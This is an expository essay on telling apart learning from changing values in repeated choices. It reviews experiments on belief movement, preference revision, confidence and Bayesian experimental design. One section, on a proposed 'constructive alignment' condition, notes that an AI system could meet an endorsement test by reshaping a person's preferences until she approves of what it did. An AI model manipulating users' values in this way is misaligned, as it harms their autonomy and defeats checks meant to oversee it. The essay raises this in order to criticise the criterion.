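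Everyone in Office B has stopped liking tea. Learning is a good explanation if they all read the same article about tea, but a poor one if they learned separately and had realistic expectations about what they might find out.

Inertia is a weak requirement, since a few people who stick to their choice are enough to satisfy it. The repeated choice also has to be between two options. With three, someone who can't tell whether she will prefer tea or coffee may pick juice as a compromise, then never pick it again from the same three once she knows.

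Both patterns assume that drinking tea does not itself affect what people choose later. Frick and colleagues distinguish history dependence, where an earlier choice reveals what someone was already like, from consumption dependence, where consuming the option forms a habit or teaches the person something. They can extend the model to cover both by recording what people received as well as what they chose. An experimenter could test for consumption dependence by letting people choose between tickets that give tea or coffee at random. People who chose the same ticket have revealed the same thing about themselves, so if the tea winners and coffee winners among them later choose differently by more than chance would produce, the drink must have caused the difference.

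### Beliefs that move too much

If the experimenter asks for a probability each time as well as a choice, the martingale property also provides a numerical test. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define two quantities for someone who gives probability p to a statement:

movement = sum of the squared changes in p

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

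Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and it is zero when the person is sure either way. For a calibrated learner, whose starting probability is correct and who updates it by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The proof is short. When a belief moves from p to q,

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)

and the right-hand side averages zero because the average of q is p.

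For example, someone waiting to see whether two fair coins will both land heads starts with a belief of 0.25 and uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, her belief drops to 0, for a total movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, her belief rises to 0.5 and then moves to 0 or 1, for a total of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so her expected movement is 0.1875, which equals her initial uncertainty.

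Suppose that over four months Maya reports probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 that tea suits her better than coffee. Her movement is 3 × 0.6² = 1.08. Her uncertainty is 0.16 at both the start and the end, so she has changed her mind three times without becoming any surer.

A calibrated learner who starts at 0.2 has only 0.16 of uncertainty to lose, so her expected movement is at most 0.16. Movement is never negative, so if it reached 1.08 more than 0.16/1.08 of the time, its average would exceed 0.16. A calibrated learner therefore moves this much with probability at most 15%, which makes Maya's movement suspicious but not conclusive. She would have to make nine swings of the same size for this bound to fall below 5%, or seven under a sharper bound that Augenblick and Rabin derive. With many participants, an experimenter can instead average movement minus uncertainty reduction and check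 whether the result is close to zero.

The statement has to mean the same thing every time. If Maya takes "suits me better" to mean whichever drink she currently prefers, her answers can change with her tastes even if her reasoning is sound. She also has to report probabilities. If she instead reported how much money she expects a year's supply of tea to be worth to her, any sequence of answers could come from learning, because the experimenter wouldn't know how wide a range of values she had thought possible.

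Excess movement might come from values that change back and forth, but bad learning also produces it. Suppose Maya is 80% sure that tea suits her better, and a night's sleep gives her a clue that is right 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, she should move to 86% if the clue favours tea and to 73% if it favours coffee. If she overreacts and treats the clue as right 80% of the time, she will move to 94% or 50%.

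| How Maya treats the clue | Expected movement | Expected reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Overreacts | 0.051 | 0.019 |

When she overreacts, bad news lowers her confidence by much more than good news raises it, so on average she falls back towards 50% and repeatedly has to regain certainty that was justified. Augenblick and Rabin show that people's beliefs also move too much when they give too little weight to what they already knew. Underreaction reduces movement, so it could hide the movement that changing values would produce.

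Excess movement seems to be common even where values are irrelevant. Augenblick and Rabin analysed forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. The forecasters' values didn't determine whether the events would happen, so preference change is not a plausible explanation. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others. An experimenter could therefore ask Maya to forecast something unrelated to her tastes, such as the weather. Her swings about tea are weak evidence of changing values if she overreacts there too, and stronger evidence if she doesn't.

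Careless reporting also inflates movement. To measure by how much, the experimenter can ask for the same probability twice in one session, then subtract the average squared difference between the two answers from each later step. Reports can also move too little. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people judged, after each of 30 trials, how likely an AI system was to be right in future. Participants saw every time whether it had been right, yet 67.3% of the time their reports did not change at all. Biswas and colleagues point out that some of these people may have changed their beliefs slightly but rounded their answers to the same number.

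### Repeating with and without feedback

People may also change an answer because they have thought about the question again. An experimenter can separate this from learning from experience by showing only some people how their choices turn out before the next repeat. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) made this comparison in *Learning in the Allais paradox*, using a well-known inconsistency in choices between gambles.

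Many people prefer a sure £30 to an 80% chance of £40, but prefer a 20% chance of £40 to a 25% chance of £30. The second pair of gambles is the first with both chances of winning divided by four. Under expected utility theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, so this change should not affect which gamble they prefer.

In Van de Kuilen and Wakker's experiment, participants chose between a safe and a risky option in fifteen pairs of this general kind. Some participants received feedback and others did not. Choices converged towards expected utility theory when people could learn from both thought and experience, but less so when they could learn only from thought. The group without feedback shows how much repetition alone changes people's answers, and the difference between the groups is the effect of seeing the outcomes.

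Van de Kuilen and Wakker suggest that genuine preferences may be the ones people show after proper learning and with real incentives. On that view, participants had much the same values throughout and got better at acting on them. This is plausible, but convergence does not prove it. Someone who watches a few gambles lose could become so cautious that she takes the safer option in every pair. Her choices would then satisfy expected utility theory, although her attitude to risk had changed. Checking whether people became consistent by moving toward riskier options as well as safer ones would help, since a general increase in caution would move them only toward safer ones.

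### What the first choice reveals and what it changes

A repeated choice is hard to interpret if making it the first time changes the person's preferences. Psychologists long believed they had shown that this happens. In a design that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, participants rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank the whole set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected item tends to fall. The usual explanation was that people feel uncomfortable about giving up the rejected item's good features, and relieve the discomfort by changing their preferences.

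Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the same result can appear even when nobody's preferences change. A ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, and her later choice gives more information about her preferences. If she ranked one print above another but then chose the lower-ranked one, she may have preferred it all along, and a second ranking is likely to show this.

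They illustrate the problem with three pieces of fruit that someone has rated equally. She chooses an apple over a banana, and then has to choose between the banana and a cherry. Even if her preferences are fixed, she should pick the banana only about a third of the time, rather than the half one might expect. There are six possible orders of preference among the three fruits, and her first choice makes three of them unlikely. In two of the remaining three, she prefers the cherry to the banana. In an experiment with this design, four-year-olds picked the option they had already rejected 37% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign of preference change because it was below 50%.

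The remedy is a control group that makes the same choice after the second ranking instead of before it. Chen and Risen had 80 people rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had initially placed seventh and ninth. Half made the choice between the two rankings, and half made it after the second. The measure of change, called spread, is the number of places the chosen print rose plus the number of places the rejected print fell. In a second study, the 100 participants knew they would receive the print they chose.

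| | Spread when people chose between the rankings | Spread when people chose after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| Second study | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

In the groups that chose last, people's evaluations of the prints moved apart before anyone had chosen between them, so choosing can't have caused the change. The difference between the groups is the better estimate of the effect of choosing. This difference was not statistically significant in the first study and was borderline in the second (p = 0.06).

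Chen and Risen also offered a proof that spread must appear under general conditions. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated but holds in a particular case. The results with art prints do not depend on the proof, so the control group is still necessary.

Later studies with such safeguards have generally found that choosing still has some effect on preferences. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 of these studies, with 2,191 participants in total, and concluded that choices change preferences.

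Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no effect of earlier choices on later ones in a large experiment with real payments. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and another that the experimenters had randomly made either clearly better or clearly worse. Nearly any sensible person would take the better one, so the experimenters in effect decided whether each participant chose or rejected the target. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. They picked the target almost equally often whether they had earlier chosen or rejected it.

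These results need not conflict. Choosing between two similar prints involves a sacrifice that people can regret, but choosing between a good lottery and an obviously bad one does not. People may also have firmer preferences about money than about art. Choices between drinks are probably more like choices between prints, so an experimenter who repeats them should not assume that the first choice left preferences unchanged.

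The lottery design would also work for drinks. An experimenter could ask office workers to choose between tea and coffee, randomly offering some a small payment to choose tea and the others a small payment to choose coffee. She would then repeat the choice without payment before serving any drinks. If the people offered payment for tea chose it more often in the repeat than the others did, choosing it would have changed them, since they had not yet tasted it.

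## Asking people to endorse or revise what they chose

When someone has answered the same question in two different ways, an experimenter can show her both answers and ask which one she stands by. Her reply may be hard to interpret, because asking whether she chose badly can mean several things. Suppose someone asks Maya in June about the coffee she drank in January. If she knew herself perfectly, she would answer like this:

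| Question | If she learned | If her values changed |
|---|---|---|
| Was the coffee a mistake by your values in January? | Yes, tea was better by 1.39 | No, coffee was better by 1.39 |
| Do you approve of it now? | No | No |
| Do you approve of how you came to want something else? | My values are the same as before | Yes or no |

Only the first question bears directly on learning. The second can't separate the two accounts, because both imply that Maya in June disapproves of January's coffee. The third assumes that her values changed, so her approval of how they changed would not show that they did. The second and third questions both ask for a retrospective endorsement, a later judgement that an earlier choice, or a change in what one wants, was right.

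The first question is also the hardest to answer. Maya has to judge the coffee by values she may no longer hold, and she could easily assume that she has always minded losing sleep. The experimenter can reduce this problem by asking soon after the choice, before her values have had much time to change. It also helps if she commits to a standard for judging her choices before she makes them.

### Confronting people with their own rules

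In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran a laboratory experiment that asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, to endorse or revise their choices. They count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by it after understanding how it conflicts with the rule. Each session lasted about an hour and had three stages.

In the first stage, participants considered six standard rules of rational choice, which economists call axioms. One of them, transitivity, says that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Merely saying that one agrees with a rule has no consequences, so Nielsen and Rehbeck let participants apply the rules to real choices. If a participant accepted transitivity and a dice roll later selected that decision for payment, she would choose between A and B and between B and C, and the choice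 of A over C would then follow automatically. If she declined the rule, she would make the last choice herself. She did not know which lotteries the rule would apply to, so accepting it made sense only if she expected to agree with it almost every time.

People might accept rules to please the experimenter or to avoid choosing themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore included six control rules that reversed the standard ones, such as a rule that picks C over A for someone who chose A over B and B over C. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10% of the time.

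In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries, mostly of kinds that had led people to break the rules in earlier experiments. For example, someone might choose a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but switch to the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 lottery is removed. This breaks the rule that removing an option they didn't want should not change their choice. Accepting a rule did not make people better at following it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had declined it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

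In the third stage, participants saw each rule they had accepted next to the lottery choices that conflicted with it. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and any of these decisions could count for payment.

| Response to the conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Control rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
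| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

The control rules work like an active control group. In a fifth of cases, people changed their choices to fit a rule that makes little sense, so some of the 47% probably reflects confusion or a general willingness to follow rules. The rest is decent evidence that participants had chosen badly by their own standards. Few people's attitudes to risk would change on their own within an hour, so most of these participants had probably just learned what their principles implied.

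A revision can also be weaker evidence than it seems. One participant reported that the inconsistent choices had been the hardest to make, and that they had switched all of them to match the rule. Someone who is almost indifferent between two lotteries gives up very little by switching, and may do it just to be consistent.

Leaving a conflict unresolved is even harder to interpret, because the person may just be tired. In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of letting the rule make it. They accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

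### How well the results hold up

Nielsen and Rehbeck's main result pools all six rules, but people treated the rules very differently. Their figures for each rule show how often participants changed their lottery choices to fit it, and how often they did so for its reversed version:

| Rule | What it requires | Changed to fit the rule | Changed to fit the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing an option you rejected doesn't change your choice | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
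| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Consistency | You always choose the same way from the same pair | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, replacing it in both doesn't change your choice | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change your choice | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
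| Stochastic dominance | You take the lottery with better chances of beating any given amount | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data one rule at a time and allowed for the possibility that one person could produce many of the conflicts. They found a reliable difference between the standard and reversed rules for only two of the six, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The differences for the other four could be chance, but participants so rarely both accepted and broke some of the reversed rules that the analysis was unlikely to detect a difference. The comparison for consistency, for example, included seven conflicts. The reanalysis therefore limits what the original experiment can establish, but it doesn't show that people broke the other four rules on purpose.

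Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. 78% accepted the rule, but 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both. Many of them presumably didn't understand what they were agreeing to. People who accepted the rule and then broke it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. In the original laboratory data, the same figures were 71% and 17%. The effect is real for this rule, but online participants left most of their violations uncorrected.

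Economists have long argued about the independence rule. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people arguments for and against their earlier choices and let them choose again. People kept breaking the rule, but the study had only 29 participants and the choices were hypothetical. Bayle and colleagues note that Humphrey and Kruse recently found the same thing in two larger experiments. It is hard to call these choices mistakes when people still make them after reading the case against them.

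Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball got a different result when they asked about retirement investments. They presented equivalent decisions in different ways, then pointed out where participants' answers conflicted, without stating a rule. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that these participants, on average, revised their answers toward what independence requires. People may find a contradiction between two of their own answers more persuasive than someone else's argument.

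Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may leave their violations of independence unrevised because they reject the rule or because it is too complicated for them to see how it applies. Revision rates can't distinguish these explanations, since people leave their choices unchanged in both cases. An experimenter could ask participants which option the rule requires in a new example, and count a failure to revise as deliberate only if they answer correctly.

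Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original design made the rules look too attractive, partly by presenting them next to absurd ones. They dropped the control rules, showed people all their relevant choices whether or not these conflicted with a rule, and used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one question, a random number from 1 to 100 decided the prize:

| Numbers | First lottery | Second lottery |
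|---|---|---|
| 1–18 | €0 | €9 |
| 19–38 | €30 | €9 |
| 39–80 | €9 | €0 |
| 81–100 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so stochastic dominance requires people to choose the first. Yet if the number drawn is above 80, someone who chose the first gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30 with the second. If she cares enough about avoiding that regret, the second lottery may suit her better, and the rule leaves out something she values.

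Among 237 people in Bonn, the average acceptance rate for the four rules tested was 61%. Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations in these two groups were intentional. But when they left out people who had declined the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, including from 73% to 43% for transitivity.

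The two papers disagree partly because they count different people. Someone who never wanted to follow a rule can't show that breaking it was a mistake by her standards, so Nielsen and Rehbeck had a reason to exclude her. But this also removes the people most likely to break the rule on purpose. The 70% figure is also hard to interpret. In about seven in ten of the intentional cases, the person had declined the rule at the start and never changed her mind. Some may have thought it through, and others may have misunderstood the rule and clicked past the chance to revise.

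The experimenter could use the same method with drinks by asking Maya in January whether she wants the office to serve her whichever drink lets her sleep better. If she accepted this rule and then ordered coffee, the experimenter would show her the conflict and the evidence about coffee and sleep. If she then switched to tea, the coffee was probably a mistake by values she had already stated. If she dropped the rule, she probably cared more about the taste. Asking her for the first time in June would not show which was true in January, because by then she would accept the rule whether she had learned what she preferred or her preference had changed.

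### Why low confidence is not an admission of error

A simpler method would be to ask people how confident they are in each choice and treat low confidence as a sign that they think they chose badly. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with choices such as one between $16 for certain and a 50% chance of $30. People tended to be more confident when they took the safe option. They took it in only 43% of the choices they rated below 50 out of 100 for confidence, compared with 78% of the rest. An analyst who discarded the low-confidence choices as errors would conclude that the people who gambled were the ones making mistakes.

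To find out what people meant by low confidence, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new participants to rate eight possible reasons for it. Four of the reasons imply that the person may have chosen badly:

- She didn't fully understand the options.
- She may have misapplied her own criteria.
- She hadn't thought carefully about what she wanted.
- She used a mental shortcut that might have misled her.

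The other four do not:

- There was more than one reasonable way to weigh the options.
- She didn't know how she would feel about the outcome.
- The option she chose was risky.
- She liked the two options almost equally.

In the risky choices, a reason from the first list got the top rating only 22% of the time, and one from the second list did 87% of the time. (These add up to more than 100% because of ties.) The riskiness of the chosen option was a top reason in half the cases. Most people were unsure how the gamble would turn out, which is different from doubting that they should have taken it.

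The results were quite different when the options involved no risk and participants only had to work out which sum of money was larger. In those choices, reasons from the first list came top 52% of the time. So the same confidence rating can mean different things in different tasks. Asking more precisely whether the choice was "actually your best decision" helped only a little. Reasons that implied a poor choice came top in 38% of risky choices, and reasons that did not imply one came top in 81%.

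People may be wrong about their own reasons. However, when Bernheim and colleagues first tested whether participants could classify other people's reasons, 83% got at least three of four examples right. Participants also cited the riskiness of their choice about twice as often when they had gambled as when they had played safe, as one would expect if they understood the question.

High confidence is no better a sign that someone chose well. In January, Maya would have been completely confident in her coffee on either account, although it was a bad choice for her on one and a good choice on the other. If she was unsure about her first cup of smoked tea, she may only have been unsure whether it would taste awful. An experimenter who records low confidence should at least ask what the person is unsure about.

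### Being glad about a change

Suppose Maya says in June that she is glad she switched to tea. People often treat expected gladness as a reason to do something. Someone who can't decide between working and going to the cinema may work because she expects to be glad tomorrow that she did. This reasoning often serves people well, but the philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009) that it can fail when the choice itself creates the attachment that later makes the person glad. A teenager who has a baby will probably love the child and be sincerely glad that she had it. Her gladness is reasonable, but it doesn't show that she was right to get pregnant at that age.

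A change in values can lead a person to approve of that change in the same way. Suppose Maya's health-conscious colleagues have made her care about sleep. Looking back, she judges the switch by her new values and sees an improvement of 1.39, although by her January values it was a loss of 1.39. She might have been just as pleased if her colleagues had made her care about something quite different.

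To test whether people approve of a change in their tastes merely because they were influenced, an experimenter could randomly expose some people to an influence in favour of tea and others to an equally strong influence in favour of coffee. If 90% of each group later approved of the change in their tastes, their approval would not show which direction was better for them. If 90% approved of moving towards tea and only 30% approved of moving towards coffee, their approval would depend on something more than having been influenced.

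Disapproval is easier to interpret than endorsement. A change in values tends to bias a person in favour of that change, so any regret she still feels carries some weight. For example, a smoker may crave cigarettes and wish she had never started to want them. She answers no to the third question put to Maya, despite the craving.

### Asking an informed earlier self

One reply to Harman's objection is that a person's later approval should count when her earlier self, given the same information, would have agreed. This explains why the cinema reasoning works, since the person deciding whether to work would probably choose to work if she knew everything she will know tomorrow. But the teenager might well decide against having a baby even if she knew exactly what it would be like, because she does not yet love the child.

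The comparison also helps to separate learning from preference change. The learning account predicts that Maya would have approved of the switch in January if she had known the facts about coffee, and the preference-change account predicts that she wouldn't have. If Maya's earlier self, given the facts, agrees with the switch, learning is enough to explain her later approval, though her values may also have changed. Elster's reversibility test checks whether a new preference survives when the old options return, whereas this comparison checks whether the person needed new values to approve of it.

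It matters what information the earlier self receives. If someone tells Maya in January that she will be glad in June, she may agree to the switch just because she likes being glad. But the influence itself would have produced that gladness, so she should also hear why she would be glad, including that her colleagues would have kept influencing her until she was. As with the taste of celeriac, she may also need experience, such as a few nights of good sleep.

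More seriously, this standard gives the earlier self a veto. Someone who cares nothing about other people might refuse to become kinder, however much she knew about what kindness is like. Her refusal would show that her later approval depended on her new values, but not that those values were worse.

### A randomised version of the comparison

Nobody can go back and inform the Maya of January, but an experimenter can randomly assign similar people to get the information with or without the suspected influence. Suppose an office offers a six-week course on sleep. It teaches people about caffeine and has them drink tea instead of coffee, but it also includes group meetings where they praise one another for giving up coffee. The experimenter suspects that the meetings are changing what people value, and runs the following test:

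1. Recruit coffee drinkers and record their beliefs about caffeine and how much they care about sleep.
2. Randomly assign half of them to the full course. Give the other half the same facts and six weeks of tea, but no meetings.
3. Afterwards, check that both groups have the same beliefs about what coffee does to them.
4. Describe to everyone the same change, from usually choosing coffee to usually choosing tea for the sake of sleep, and ask whether they approve of it for themselves.

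The second group is used to estimate how the first group's earlier selves would have judged the change if they had been informed. Suppose 80% of the people on the full course approve of the change. If 70% of those without the meetings also approve, information and experience can explain most of the approval. If only 35% do, the meetings raised approval by 45 percentage points.

The experiment can set limits on how many people approve only because of the meetings, but it can't identify which people they are. In the second case, at least 45% of people would approve after the full course but not without the meetings, and at most 65% would, because 35% approve without them. They therefore make up between 56% and 81% of those who approve after the full course. In the first case, that share is between 12.5% and 37.5%, so even there Maya's approval could be a result of the meetings.

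The experimenter should count everyone assigned to the course, including those who drop out, since people who dislike being influenced may be the first to leave. Step 3 is also essential because if the meetings taught people more about caffeine than the written facts did, a gap in approval could be due to learning. Six weeks of tea may itself change people's tastes. This would not explain a gap between the groups, since both drink it, but it could make the second group a poor substitute for people whose tastes had never changed. A third group that gets only the facts would help show how much the tea matters.

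### Endorsement as a condition on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran turn retrospective endorsement into a formal condition that an AI system should meet when it affects what people want. They write it as

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, including how the person's beliefs and preferences developed, and θ_T is her preferences at the end. D measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back on τ with those final preferences, and is high if she would rather some readily available part of τ had gone differently. The condition requires D to stay below a small tolerance, ε.

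This condition is too easy to meet by the standard of the informed earlier self. If sleep has a value of 2.78 in Maya's final preferences, she will be satisfied with the switch to tea whether she learned about the coffee or someone changed her values. A system could satisfy the condition by changing θ_T until she approved of whatever it had done.

In addition to endorsement, Kanwal and Tran require that a person's preferences not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. This condition would rule out many large manipulations, but it can also exclude a large change that the person would have welcomed in advance and allow a small one that the system deliberately produced. It also compares average preferences, so a system that was equally likely to push someone in either of two opposite directions might appear to have no influence.

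A third condition requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. This would prevent a system from winning approval by making people more mistaken about those facts, although it would not stop a system from changing Maya's values with true but vivid messages about sleep.

Their model keeps beliefs and preferences separate, so one could add the missing comparison by also measuring dissatisfaction using the person's initial preferences, θ_0, and accurate information about what happened. Maya would then approve of the switch if the learning account is right and object to it if the preference-change account is right.

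Requiring approval from both the earlier and the later self would be too strict as a general rule. Kanwal and Tran point out that people's existing preferences may come from addiction or discrimination, and that intervening may sometimes be necessary to protect their agency. A person with an addiction, even if well informed, might refuse treatment that she would later be grateful for. It would be more reasonable to treat disagreement between the two selves as a reason to look into how the change came about, and to ask the person whether she also approves of how it happened.

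## Choosing the next probe with Bayesian experimental design

Every probe demands at least some patience from the person, so an experimenter who can't use them all has to decide which to try next. Bayesian experimental design helps her choose. Before running anything, she calculates how much each probe should reduce her uncertainty, averaged over the responses she might get.

Suppose Maya has moved from coffee to tea, and the experimenter has two explanations left. Maya may have learned that caffeine costs her sleep, or she may have acquired a taste for tea. The experimenter could tell her, truthfully, that the office machine now makes decaffeinated coffee that tastes the same as before. This news should bring her back to coffee if she gave it up for her sleep, but should matter little if she now prefers the taste of tea. Alternatively, the experimenter could offer her the original choice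 again with no new information. She estimates the chance that Maya will switch back to coffee as follows:

| Probe | If Maya learned | If her preferences changed |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the decaf | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Repeated choice | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The repeated choice has a slightly higher figure under preference change because a taste that has moved once may move back.

These figures are averages, because an explanation alone doesn't determine what Maya will do. If she learned, her response also depends on whether she believes the coffee is decaffeinated. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she believes it, and that she switches with probability 0.8 if she does and 0.3 if she doesn't. The average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. The hidden variable is therefore the explanation together with its parameters, such as how readily Maya believes news about coffee. The experimenter needs a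 starting probability, or prior, for each combination, even if the only question is which explanation is true.

### Measuring information in bits

The usual measure of how informative a probe will be is mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the explanation after seeing the response:

I(E; Y | x) = sum over e and y of: p(e) × p(y | e, x) × log₂[p(e | y, x) / p(e)]

p(y | e, x) = sum over θ of: p(y | e, θ, x) × p(θ | e)

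Here x is the probe, y is a response, e is an explanation and θ stands for the explanation's parameters. p(e) is the explanation's prior probability, and p(e | y, x) is its probability after the response. The second line is the averaging that produced the 0.7. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

If the experimenter thinks the two explanations equally likely, she starts with one bit of uncertainty. She gives Maya a 0.45 probability of switching after the news about decaf, the average of 0.7 under learning and 0.2 under preference change. By Bayes' rule, a switch would raise the probability of learning to 0.35/0.45, or 0.78, and leave 0.76 bits of uncertainty. If Maya stayed with tea, the probability of learning would fall to 0.27, leaving 0.85 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits, so the probe would remove 0.19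 bits on average. Repeating the choice would remove 0.008 bits on average, about a twenty-fourth as much.

The experimenter can use this calculation in a loop:

1. Predict how Maya would respond to each available probe under each explanation.
2. Choose the most informative probe, allowing for its cost.
3. Run it and observe her response.
4. Update the probabilities of the explanations and their parameters, then return to step 1.

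Measuring a parameter can make a probe more informative. Suppose the experimenter also asks Maya whether she believes the coffee is decaffeinated, and she is equally likely to believe it under both explanations. The expected information gain from the information probe then rises from 0.19 to 0.22 bits, because staying with tea is strong evidence against preference learning only if she believes the coffee is decaffeinated.

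### What a probe is worth

Bits don't measure how much the experimenter should pay for a probe. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1 to her and a wrong one is worth 0. If she guesses without a probe, her expected payoff is 0.5. With the information probe, she can diagnose learning if Maya switches and preference change if Maya doesn't. She will be right 70% of the time if Maya learned and 80% of the time if Maya's preferences changed, so her expected payoff is 0.75. The best diagnostic rule for the repeated choice gives 0.55. She should therefore pay at most 0.25 for the information probe and 0.05 for the repeated choice. If the information probe costs 0.22 and the repeated choice costs 0.01, the repeated choice is the better buy because its net gain is 0.04, compared with 0.03 for the information probe.

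A probe can also be informative without raising the expected payoff on its own. After a switch has raised the probability of learning to 0.78, a fresh probe as good as the first would provide an expected 0.13 bits. But even a result pointing to preference change would leave learning at 0.57, so the diagnosis would stay the same and the extra payoff would be zero. Two such probes together would raise the expected payoff by 0.07, because two results pointing to preference change would overturn the diagnosis. An experimenter who considers only the next probe's payoff may therefore stop too early, which is one reason to choose probes by their expected information in bits. These figures assume that each probe errs independently of the others, which probably wouldn't be true of a second message about the same coffee.

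### When the designer leaves out an explanation

The calculation can mislead if the probabilities put into it are wrong. Conlon's reminders made people choose an option more often without telling them anything new, and news about the office coffee could have the same effect on someone whose tastes have changed. Suppose this attention effect raises that person's chance of switching from 0.2 to 0.6. The information probe then provides only 0.008 bits on average, and a switch should raise the probability of learning from 0.5 to just 0.54. A designer who doesn't know about the attention effect will still raise it to 0.78, and will expect 75% of her diagnoses to be right when only 55% will be.

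Testing more people wouldn't reveal the mistake. If everyone in a large office had acquired a taste for tea, the news would make 60% of them switch. The designer would conclude that 80% of them had learned about caffeine, because under her assumptions 60% of a group with that many learners would also switch.

She can guard against this error by including the possible attention effect in her model. If she thinks the effect is as likely to exist as not, she should use 0.4 for the chance of a switch under preference change. The probe's expected information gain is then 0.07 bits, and a switch raises the probability of learning to 0.64. Because the expected gain is lower, she might also look for a better probe, such as the same news with an active control group.

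Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, faced the same problem with real participants when they compared models of how people play a simple game. One player knows which of two states the world is in and chooses to stop or go. Stopping pays both players 1. If the first player goes, the other chooses left or right without knowing the state. The experimenters could vary the probability of each state and set the largest prize between 2 and 6. They calculated that equally likely states and a largest prize close to 2 would best separate three models.

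Balietti and colleagues also emailed 811 researchers to ask which design they would use. Among the 55 who finished the survey, the most common suggestion was even odds and a prize of 6, which would cost more and, by the team's calculation, reveal less. The team then ran five versions of the game online. The models' fits differed most in the version the team had calculated to be best and in one that earlier researchers had used. Overall, a model in which players reason their way to an equilibrium did best of the three, although a different model did best in the version the surveyed researchers had suggested most often.

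This inconsistency led the experimenters to add a fourth model, in which people tend to repeat actions that have been rewarded. It fitted the data best in all five versions. The optimal design had separated the original three models, but the winner among them was only the best of an incomplete list. The experiment is good evidence that calculation can improve on expert intuition, but it is less direct evidence about learning and preference change, because the models differed in how people reason about the game and none involved a change in what people value.

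### Models that can only be simulated

The formula for mutual information requires the likelihood, which is the probability of each possible response under each explanation. This is easy to calculate in Maya's example, which has only two responses. In a more realistic model, Maya might learn from each cup, grow bored, and switch between exploring and sticking with what she knows. To find the probability of 60 drinks in a particular order, the experimenter might have to add up the probabilities of that order occurring with each possible sequence of hidden states. But the experimenter can often simulate such a model even when this sum can't be computed.

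*Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Simulator Models of Cognition* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2021) uses simulations to choose experiments. The method draws a model and its parameters from the prior, simulates a participant's responses to a candidate design, and repeats this many times. It then trains a neural network on the results to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information, and searches for the design with the highest bound. After the experiment, the same network can be used to estimate which model produced a participant's responses.

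They tested the method on three models of how people choose between slot machines. Each simulated participant played three machines in two blocks of 30 rounds. Experimenters usually give the machines moderate chances of paying out, but the method chose chances of 0, 0 and 0.6 for one block and 1, 1 and 0 for the other. Extreme values like these probably help because they make the player's choices less ambiguous. A player who has found a machine that always pays has no need to leave it, so any further switching is evidence about her strategy. The optimised designs identified the true model considerably more often than the usual designs.

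All the participants in that test were simulated. A later tutorial, *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2023), reports an online experiment with real people. The optimised designs were again more efficient at determining which model best described each person.

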